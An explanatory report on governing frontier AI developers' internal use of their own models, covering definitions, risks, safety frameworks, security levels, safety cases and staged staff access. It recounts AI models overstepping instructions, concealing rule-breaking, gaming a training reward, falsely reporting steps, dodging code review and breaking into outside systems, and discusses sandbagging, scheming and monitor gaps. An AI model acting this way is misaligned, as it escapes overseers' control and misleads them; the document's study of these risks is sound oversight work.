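# Proposals for governing the internal deployment of frontier AI models

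## What internal deployment is and what the proposals try to control

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company later releases that model. Frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and some others), give a new model to their own staff first. Engineers use it to write code, and researchers use it to run experiments. Increasingly, it also works as an agent, carrying out long tasks on company computers without a person directing each step. Customers get the model weeks or months later, if at all. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.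 Delaney and colleagues believe the gap has since shrunk, though companies often don't disclose it.

The best-documented case of internal deployment is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and test results, staff got an early version for general use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had first held it back for 24 hours to check whether it might act against the company, which it had not done with any earlier model. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced the model, offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, and said it would not make it generally available.

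Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use during those six weeks, nearly all involving early versions of Mythos Preview. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped every similar job across the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it posted internal technical material on a public web page when the user had not wanted it to. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to staff. The company's general risk report from that February did not cover them. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, points out that the report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic published its assessment of the risks from Mythos Preview on the day it announced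 the model.

Some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff use heavily for coding and agentic work but that the company does not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

### Two definitions

Researchers disagree about which models a rule on internal deployment should cover. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) rejects the word "exclusively" and counts any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, even if the public can also use it. A privileged task can be AI research, machine learning engineering, producing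 training data, evaluating models, safety research, or maintaining the core systems on which all of this runs.

The two definitions give different results for Mythos Preview. Both cover it from 24 February until 7 April, when the partners got access and "exclusively" stopped being true. Read literally, a rule built on the first definition would have lapsed that day, even though Anthropic kept using the model internally. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the announcement, describes heavy use in research, model training and security. A rule built on the second definition would have stayed in force. In other cases, the first definition is the broader one. If a company lets only its marketing team use an unreleased model, to draft copy, that is internal deployment for Stix and colleagues but probably not for Charnock and colleagues.

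Delaney and colleagues take an intermediate position. They count unreleased models and any version of a released model that staff can run with greater abilities, wider access or fewer filters.

Which definition is better depends on the danger. The second fits better if the concern is what a model might do to the company's own systems, because the model's permissions don't change when it is released. Exclusivity matters more if the concern is that outsiders don't know how capable the model is and so can't judge what a thief could do with it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a separate term, "unreleased models", for that problem.

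### What sets internal use apart

Stix and colleagues describe three features of internal use: the safeguards on the system, who has access to it, and the work it does.

Internal models may have weaker safeguards than public ones. A developer trains its public models to refuse harmful requests and often adds filters. It also keeps "helpful-only" versions, which comply with whatever the user asks, for research and for measuring what a model could do if misused. Stix and colleagues argue that incentives also favor weaker safeguards internally. A safe product protects the company's reputation with customers, and that pressure is weaker for a tool that only colleagues see. Safeguards also tend to reduce capability somewhat, so staff have a reason to want them loosened. In 2025 this was mostly conjecture, and they acknowledged that outsiders could check little of it.

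From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company document that disclosed this lapse also reports that unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it now monitors most internal use of frontier agents and is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Preventing accidents takes more than a written policy, because someone also has to check that the protections are switched on.

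Internal deployment gives some people privileged access to a model. They can use it before anyone else, and they may be the whole company, a few teams or a handful of executives. Limiting access to a small group reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but also the number who would notice misuse. Insiders may also be able to write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request. Stix and colleagues imagine an employee who instructs the model to always serve that employee's interests.

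To do research, the model itself also needs access to the company's code, computing power and training systems, and perhaps to the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that anyone would need to copy it. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview could not manage access controls but had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company had analysed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that its internal research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a company uses its models to build better models, which then help to build even better ones.

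Stix and colleagues give a rough calculation of how much AI systems doing research could speed up progress. They start from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, so that after a year a developer can match the same performance with a third of the computing power. They then suppose that AI systems raise the yearly gain to ninefold. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but a ninefold gain equals two ordinary years of improvement (3 × 3), so the speed has doubled and an ordinary year's progress takes six months. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold gain each year, and an ordinary year's progress would take four months. The calculation assumes that the speed-up stays constant. The larger worry is that each new model increases it, which leaves people less and less time to test one model before the next takes over its work.

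### Four dangers

The danger that gets the most attention is a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, acting on the company's own systems. It might do deliberately poor work on safety research, plant weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of later models, or copy itself out of the company's control. The hardest version to deal with is scheming, in which the model pursues such goals covertly while appearing to behave. A competent schemer would pass many of the tests meant to catch it. So far the evidence for scheming consists mainly of clumsy examples in controlled experiments. The Mythos Preview incidents happened on real company systems but were less alarming than scheming. Anthropic concluded that they were reckless attempts to finish assigned tasks, with no separate hidden goal, although early versions did in rare cases conceal that they had broken a rule.

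Chan (2025), writing for METR in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, argued that tests run just before release do nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. The harm may already have happened by the time the tests are run.

Another danger is an insider threat, meaning someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses a model or helps others do so. A helpful-only version would give such a person expert help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon without refusing. Stix and colleagues mention that an employee could also do something subtler and tamper with training data so that each later generation of models stays loyal to that employee.

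Theft is a closely related risk. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) argues that internal models may be well ahead of public ones in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, which makes them attractive targets for foreign states, and that current security is probably not good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker. A thief who got the weights could remove the safety training and use the model for AI research. However, Delaney and colleagues think that stealing an internally deployed model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a released one, and possibly harder. Internal deployment adds to the risk mostly because the model is more valuable to a thief, but also because an insider might help.

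Finally, a company, or a few people within it, could use a rapidly improving model to gain power without outsiders noticing. New data centres are hard to hide, but Stix and colleagues point out that faster progress through better software might not require any, so governments would get no warning. They describe how this could lead to economic dominance and, at the extreme, to a small group using AI to seize control of a state, which has historically required many willing accomplices. These scenarios are hypothetical and involve models much stronger than those of 2025. The concern also exists within the industry. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranked AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

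A remedy for one of these dangers may do nothing for another. For example, software that monitors AI agents for sabotage is of little use against an executive who controls the software.

### Safety frameworks and the range of proposals

The main tool developers already have is the safety framework, a published policy setting out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. For example, a developer might commit to tighter security and stronger filters once a model can seriously help someone make a biological weapon. It then tests new models against that threshold.

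Most frameworks were first written around public release because many of the harms they addressed came from customers, who gain access at release. Release also involves a decision and a date, which make it a natural checkpoint. Internal use has no such checkpoint because, as Charnock and colleagues observe, developers keep retraining internal systems and connecting them to new tools. Some frameworks now also cover some internal use. Anthropic's risk reports are now supposed to cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public ones, and OpenAI applies its framework to internal agents that substantially advance the frontier.

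The proposals differ on who should control internal deployment. Under some, developers would bind themselves with thresholds, tests, access rules and oversight boards that apply before staff get a model. Stix and colleagues mostly take this approach. Their five recommendations are scheming detection and control, internal usage policies, oversight frameworks, targeted transparency, and disaster resilience plans. The last two also involve governments.

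Other proposals emphasize keeping outsiders informed through regular reports on internal use, which laws in California and New York now require in some form. Charnock and colleagues favour reporting but concede that outsiders without access to the models can hardly verify what a developer writes. Because of this difficulty, more demanding proposals would have outside evaluators work inside the company and give someone other than the developer the power to block internal deployment. The remaining proposals would slow internal use, either by requiring a fixed wait before a new model may help build its successors or by capping the computing power a company uses for AI research.

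## Extending safety-framework thresholds to models used inside the company

Stix and colleagues first recommend that developers amend their safety frameworks to cover internal use explicitly. Developers would then apply the same thresholds and safeguards before giving a model to staff as they do before releasing it to customers, and would test specifically for scheming.

The main attraction of this approach is that many developers already have frameworks they could amend. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published frameworks as of December 2025. Nine of these frameworks had capability thresholds, eleven had measures to protect model weights from theft, and eight had conditions for halting development. Amending a framework to cover internal use is a smaller step than setting up a new body or passing a law. The amended text might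 also be legally binding, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

The rule is also conditional, so a company that thinks dangerous capabilities are far off can accept strict requirements for models that have them, because until then it only has to run the tests. This argument was more persuasive in 2025 than it is now. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that its model Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability, the first model to do so. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

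A conditional rule also has no effect until the company notices that the condition is met. During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and was not monitoring that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A threshold can fail in the same way if the company relies on its expectations and tests too late.

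### What has to change in a framework

Internal use has no release date to trigger an assessment, so someone has to choose another event. The natural choice is the day staff outside the training team first get access to the model.

Assessing a model before internal deployment can miss problems that only appear with use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited group inside the company tried a model built for long-running tasks and saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and later restored limited access. A framework therefore also needs to list later events that call for a new assessment, such as further training or access to more sensitive systems.

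The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 requires the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. This requirement covers only risks from misalignment in high-stakes work and from automated research.

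The deadline is counted from the day Anthropic reaches this conclusion, which may be well after staff begin using the model. With Mythos Preview, 42 days passed between general staff access and the published risk assessment. Under the July rule, the assessment would have been late only if Anthropic had reached its conclusion within the first 12 of those days.

Most frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. These risks remain when only staff use a model, because an insider could misuse it or someone could steal it. But skill at AI research and skill at deceiving overseers matter more inside the company than outside it, and frameworks cover them unevenly. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework listed only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all included AI research in some form. Only Google DeepMind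 had a category called misalignment, though xAI and Naver listed loss of control.

AI research ability is hard to turn into a threshold. Under Anthropic's definition, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The company also considers the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

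Doubling here means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. If an ordinary year brings a 9-fold gain (threefold from more computing power times threefold from better algorithms), a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain. As Anthropic points out, doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

The doubling test is a slow trigger for internal safeguards, because measuring the speed of progress takes months and the model responsible for the speedup is already in use during that time. Anthropic can also act on a doubling that it expects, but employees who want to keep using the model will find it easier to dispute a forecast than a test result.

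Scheming is also hard to place on a scale of ability, because the danger depends on what the company lets the model do. Anthropic therefore combines ability and use in one threshold. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. The combination must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more permissions, without training a new one.

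### Why customer safeguards don't work on staff

Most misuse safeguards in existing frameworks are designed to stop misuse by customers. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, add filters, and look for suspicious accounts and close them. Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse, for example, include filters, vetting of users exempted from the filters, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

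Refusals, filters and account bans work badly inside the company. The company can't require every version of a model to refuse harmful requests, because safety researchers need helpful-only versions. Some staff can also retrain a model or switch off its filters. Closing an account stops a customer who has no other way to reach the model. It does less to stop an engineer who can run the model directly on the company's research computers, and it may not stop an executive who can overrule the security team. If the danger comes from the model itself, there may be no guilty user to ban, because an agent could sabotage a training run while working for an employee who never asked it to.

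Security standards can have the same gap. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy so that its main security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, according to its public change log (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working under the influence of a state. A company could have met the amended standard and still been vulnerable to theft by its own skilled employees.

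Safeguards for internal use must limit what the model can reach and let other people see what it does. For misalignment, Anthropic suggests dividing up internal systems, reviewing model-written code, and monitoring or restricting what models do. A developer could also present evidence that its models can't carry out serious sabotage unnoticed, or aren't inclined to try. To guard against insiders at the AI research threshold, Anthropic recommends an internal usage policy with controls strong enough that even the chief executive can't get around it.

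OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the most concrete example of a threshold tied to a safeguard of this kind. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

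OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under these targets, a model could continue for up to an hour after the activity is first detected, which is a long time for an agent that is good at hacking.

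The requirement becomes stricter as models become more capable. For models at least as capable as one called Sol, OpenAI requires monitoring of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and of evaluations when they involve tools. Once the company judged that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including ordinary work by staff. For cyber risk, this threshold therefore already does much of what Stix and colleagues want thresholds to do generally.

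### Keeping a model from staff altogether

An amended framework also has to cover the case where no safeguard is good enough and staff shouldn't get the model. A company that only postpones a release loses sales but can still use the model for its own research. If it also withholds the model from staff, it loses that research help too, possibly while a competitor carries on.

A complete ban on internal use is also impractical, because someone has to run the model to test or fix it. The strictest workable option would probably be to let a small group use the model only for safety work.

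OpenAI came fairly close to this with Astra. In August 2026 it reported that many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, and that safety and alignment work would move first. It had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. So a leading developer will accept delays of weeks for internal safety, at least after a public embarrassment. It is much less clear that a developer would accept a delay of many months for a model that had so far caused no trouble.

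### Security level 4

Stix and colleagues want developers to protect a model's weights at SL4 or higher by the time the model reaches one particular threshold, the ability to replace a top AI researcher. SL4 is the fourth of five security levels that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, defines by the kind of attacker a company can probably stop. At SL3, a company can probably stop criminal gangs and most insiders. At SL4, it can probably also stop most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups. At SL5, it can probably also stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

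Tying SL4 to research ability makes sense because a rival that stole a model capable of AI research would gain the equivalent of a large staff of researchers, limited mainly by its computing power. The developer's monitoring and access rules wouldn't apply to the stolen copy. SL4 security has to be in place by the time the model reaches the threshold, because a company that waits for a test result before rebuilding its security will be exposed until the work is finished.

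Anthropic also refers to SL4, but at a later point and in less binding terms. Stix and colleagues would require SL4 once a model could replace one top researcher. Anthropic's threshold, described above, is reached only when a model could replace the entire research staff or when progress doubles in speed. The company thinks adequate protection would then "likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4". It uses similar wording for models that could help a well-funded team develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons.

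In both cases, SL4 is part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Its own plan at the AI research threshold includes ambitious security research projects and complete logs of critical development work. AI systems would search these logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic concedes that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards. A model's ability to match one top researcher would be a reasonable threshold of this kind, although developers would first have to agree on how to test for it.

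Even SL4 is mostly about theft. An agent with permission to edit the training code can do serious damage without taking the weights anywhere.

### What the existing frameworks already cover

Anthropic's policy covers internal use mainly through risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report must cover at least those internal models that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic gave staff such a model between reports, it must explain in the next one how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

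These clauses require Anthropic to explain itself, often afterwards, but they don't make staff wait before using a model. The amendment that Stix and colleagues propose would require particular safeguards before anyone starts work with the model. Anthropic already does some checking before internal deployment, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on that review process. The company could probably drop the process without amending the policy, though it has promised to report noteworthy changes to the safeguards it describes.

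OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, has two levels. If a model under development reaches the upper level, Critical, the framework requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans", which clearly covers models that only staff use. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but in September it was still using the existing thresholds to classify Astra.

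OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened its internal controls immediately, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached that level. Acting when a company cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold is the right approach for internal use, because waiting for certainty would leave the model running without the extra safeguards.

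The framework leaves a gap at its lower level, High. A model at that level needs security controls during development, but the main safeguards against harm are required only before deployment. That requirement might not apply to a High model that only staff use, unless the model is an internal agent that substantially advances the frontier, which the framework covers.

Scheming is also missing from the three categories of capability that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company covers loss of control in a separate document, published in May to explain how it meets its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). The framework does discuss misalignment during internal deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, welcomed this as a great improvement on the first version but found the proposed safeguards inadequate. It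 also didn't consider the framework much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

The revised framework may go further than Stix and colleagues asked. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would usually be before most staff could use the model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release, with alignment tests and close monitoring. OpenAI says it is working on a framework to codify its training practices.

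Google DeepMind builds its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, has such levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. The definition doesn't depend on release, so a model can reach a level while only staff can use it. With this version, Google DeepMind also extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the machine learning research levels.

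The term "large-scale" would exclude a dozen people with access to a helpful-only model, though they may pose a greater risk of insider misuse than a large deployment. Stix and colleagues' amendment would cover this case because it would apply to any internal use of a highly capable model, however few people had access.

### Rewriting the thresholds

A developer that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them, and is most tempted to when a model is about to cross one. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, recounts that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The third version, from February 2026, moved the strictest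 requirements into the recommendations for the industry.

The timing of Anthropic's change to its thresholds looks bad. Its older policy had separate thresholds for fully automating entry-level AI research and for dramatically speeding up progress. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research ability, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, it released the third version of the policy, which kept only the more demanding kind of threshold.

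Anthropic said it moved the threshold because, if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. It had also already begun to write voluntarily the detailed argument about misalignment risks that the old threshold would have required. The change doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to avoid crossing the old threshold, but the rewrite made it less clear to staff in advance what would stop them from using a model.

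OpenAI has loosened its framework too. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 version allowed the company to consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". A similar exception for internal use would be even easier to invoke, because a company can always suspect that its rivals are using a stronger model internally.

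Defenders of published thresholds can reply that outsiders at least have something to check, and that a company can't weaken a public rule quietly. There is some evidence for this. Fortune reported OpenAI's change the day after it happened. When readers complained that Anthropic's new threshold for AI research could mean two things, the company clarified it in a new version 37 days after the first. Anthropic's policy also says that the board must approve any change, and that the company must publish the new text, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect. California law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so one that wanted to skip a safeguard would have to amend its framework first.

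However, the reply is weaker for internal models than for public ones. Outside researchers can test a released model and dispute the developer's claim that it is below a threshold. With an internal model, they can compare two versions of a policy but can't check whether the model is below the threshold. Thresholds for internal use would be easier to check if developers also had to publish simple facts about each model, such as the date staff got access and the safeguards running that day.

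## Testing and approval before staff get access

When METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025, many safety frameworks tied their tests to public release. METR argued that this timing suits products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer. A powerful AI model can harm outsiders before any customer has it, through theft, misuse by an employee or the model's own actions. METR thought dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology were a better comparison, since society demands strict security for those long before anyone uses them.

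METR still wanted tests before release, but it also wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before a model is widely used inside the company. It asked them to forecast what their next models would be able to do, and to avoid building any that their safeguards couldn't handle.

Forecasts matter because someone could steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, even if the company never uses the model. A test before staff get access comes too late to prevent that. Requiring approval for staff access mainly helps with dangers other than theft.

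In July 2026, eighteen months after METR proposed its minimum, the Future of Life Institute made the same request of OpenAI. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use instead of afterwards.

### The steps before anyone gets the model

Stix and colleagues turn this request into a procedure that ends with a decision on whether staff may use the model.

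The first checks happen during training, when problems are easiest to fix because staff don't yet depend on the model. Anthropic screens its training tasks for ones that a model could pass by cheating, then uses automated monitors to look for cheating during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that hadn't mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy.

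The next step is to test the model for dangerous capabilities. The results determine how much security the model needs and how carefully the company should choose its first users.

A scheming model could sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly on these tests, and the company would then choose its safeguards based on false results. Stix and colleagues therefore want qualified experts to run the scheming tests. They want outside experts to have adequate time and to be allowed to read the model's reasoning and retrain it. They also expect companies will need to check whether their safeguards would hold against a scheming model that had passed every test. This check is valuable because people disagree about how far to trust tests that a model may recognise as tests.

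The company then writes a safety case for the work it plans, and someone with the authority to refuse decides whether to go ahead. Stix and colleagues propose giving this decision to a board separate from the team that ran the tests. They also propose giving staff a system card along with the model, so that these first users know what it can do and what to watch for.

### What a safety case for internal use has to argue

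*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) explains that safety cases come from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. A safety case for an AI model used internally has to cover a particular job in a particular setting. A model that is safe as a coding assistant, with an engineer reading each change, may be unsafe as an agent that runs experiments overnight.

One way to build the argument is to list the harmful actions that would matter most and give evidence that each is unlikely. A speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that these actions are usually the first important steps towards a catastrophe, such as tampering with the results of safety experiments, rather than catastrophes themselves. The speaker's team produced a few dozen small claims about why each step was unlikely.

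Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview follows this method. Anthropic considered six things the model might do inside the company, including undermining particular safety projects and keeping an unauthorised copy of itself running on company computers.

To cause harm in any of these ways, the model has to attempt the action and succeed. Anthropic assesses the two separately. It uses behavioural tests, training records, early internal use and experience with previous models to assess whether the model would make an attempt, and looks at its own monitoring and security to assess whether the attempt would succeed. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also admitted errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security that it would consider unacceptable with a more capable model.

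Splitting the risk this way can make it look smaller than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model attempts something harmful and a 1 in 20 chance that an attempt succeeds. The combined risk is 1 in 2,000. But both estimates may depend on the belief that the model is bad at hiding what it does. If that belief is wrong, the chances might be 1 in 10 and 1 in 2, which would make the combined risk 1 in 20, a hundred times higher.

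The first claim in Anthropic's August 2026 argument is that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did, according to Mowshowitz. The argument divides the risk into misalignment that the company knows about, unknown misalignment that affects most of what a model does, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz agrees that the formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in it.

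Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved badly. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and Anthropic found out only when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search its records. It found three break-ins in roughly 141,000 transcripts, and later found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after these and similar incidents.

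A safety case for public release has to cover more than one for internal deployment. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it added two dangers to its list: that the model might undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments. It also had to show that filters would stop people outside the company from using the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

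An internal case can leave out these customers, but it also has less evidence. Anthropic trusted Mythos Preview partly because earlier models had shown no warning signs of dangerous hidden goals after deployment. A model used only inside the company can't build up a public record of this kind. Anthropic already gave this evidence less weight for Mythos Preview because the model was such a large improvement on its predecessor.

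The April assessment also leaves out two risks that a complete internal case would need to cover. It excludes deliberate misuse by people, such as an employee misusing a helpful-only version. It also excludes honest mistakes, although an agent that deletes the wrong data by accident can do as much damage as one that does so recklessly.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. Anthropic (2025) took about two months to get from the last evidence to the final version of its first pilot safety case, on Claude Opus 4. Staff won't wait that long for every new version of a model. A company could probably avoid this delay by writing the argument in advance and filling in the results for each model, with a short case before a handful of testers get access and a full one before the whole staff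 does.

A safety case can also have an elaborate structure but little evidence. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. METR found that the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most relevant tests.

### Staged access so far

Staged access is familiar in the industry. In its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, lists staged deployment as one way to control who can use a model. Anthropic has given the most detailed account of staging access internally.

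Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as checks during training suggested it was ready. But it kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of its agentic tools for 24 hours and gave it only to a small testing group. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They reran a week of staff requests to coding agents with the new model. They suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and looked for changes in its behaviour. They also tried to get it to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation before lifting the block.

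The team found no sign of a consistent hidden goal, and the model refused to steal its weights even under pressure. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported steps it hadn't carried out. These findings would have justified a further stage with a few hundred users, but the company went straight from a small testing group to general internal use.

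The worst behaviour appeared only after that. Anthropic says this is because its automated tester struggles to imitate very long work sessions, the worst failures are rare, and a 24-hour limit makes people concentrate on obvious problems. A small group also uses a model in fewer ways than a whole company does. Anthropic still considers the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it with more realistic tests.

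OpenAI's staged trial of its model for long-running tasks worked better in one respect, because the failures appeared while only a limited group had access. Some models may never be available to more than a small group. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy an internal model called Model 1 widely, even among its own staff.

### An illustration with three gates

In a hypothetical example, a company with 3,000 employees has trained a model for coding and research. It wants to give the model to 20 testers, then to 200 researchers, and finally to all employees.

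Before the 20 testers get the model, the company reviews the training records and the capability test results. It also confirms that the test environment has no connection to the internet or to important company systems. The safety case can be short at this point because it rests mostly on the model being unable to reach anything valuable. The model should go back for more training if the records show it trying to hide its actions from its grader. Anthropic found one case in which Mythos Preview reasoned about how to do this without writing any of that reasoning down.

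The 200 researchers need the model to work on real code with real computing power, so the short argument no longer holds. The company needs a full safety case for coding and research, with results from scheming tests and from long tasks that the testers gave the model. It also needs evidence that its monitors work, for example from exercises in which a model misbehaves on purpose. If the model gets around a restriction and the monitors miss it, the company should keep the model with the testers and repair the monitoring. The model might also need more training, but that wouldn't be enough, because the monitors could also miss the next failure.

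Before everyone gets access, the company studies several weeks of the researchers' use. It looks for an explanation of every serious incident, confirms that the monitors cover every tool through which staff can reach the model, and compares how people use the model with the assumptions in the safety case. If an incident occurs that was very unlikely according to the safety case, the company should limit access to the 20 testers until it understands why. It should also return to testers-only access if an agent tries to escape review. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 once tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

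How long each stage should last depends on how rare the failures are. In internal use, Anthropic's monitors found Mythos Preview trying to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its outputs, and earlier versions being clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%. If a failure has probability p in each output, the chance of seeing it at least once in n outputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. If the true rates were equal to Anthropic's upper limits, the company would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the first kind of failure and 1.5 million for the second.

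Suppose each person generates 500 outputs a day. The 20 testers would produce 30,000 outputs in three days but would need 150 days to produce 1.5 million. The 200 researchers would produce 1.5 million in 15 days, and the whole staff would do so in one. One day of testing by the 20 testers would have a 63% chance of revealing the first kind of failure but only a 2% chance of revealing the second. These figures assume that every output is equally likely to go wrong and that the monitors recognise every failure, so the real times would probably be longer.

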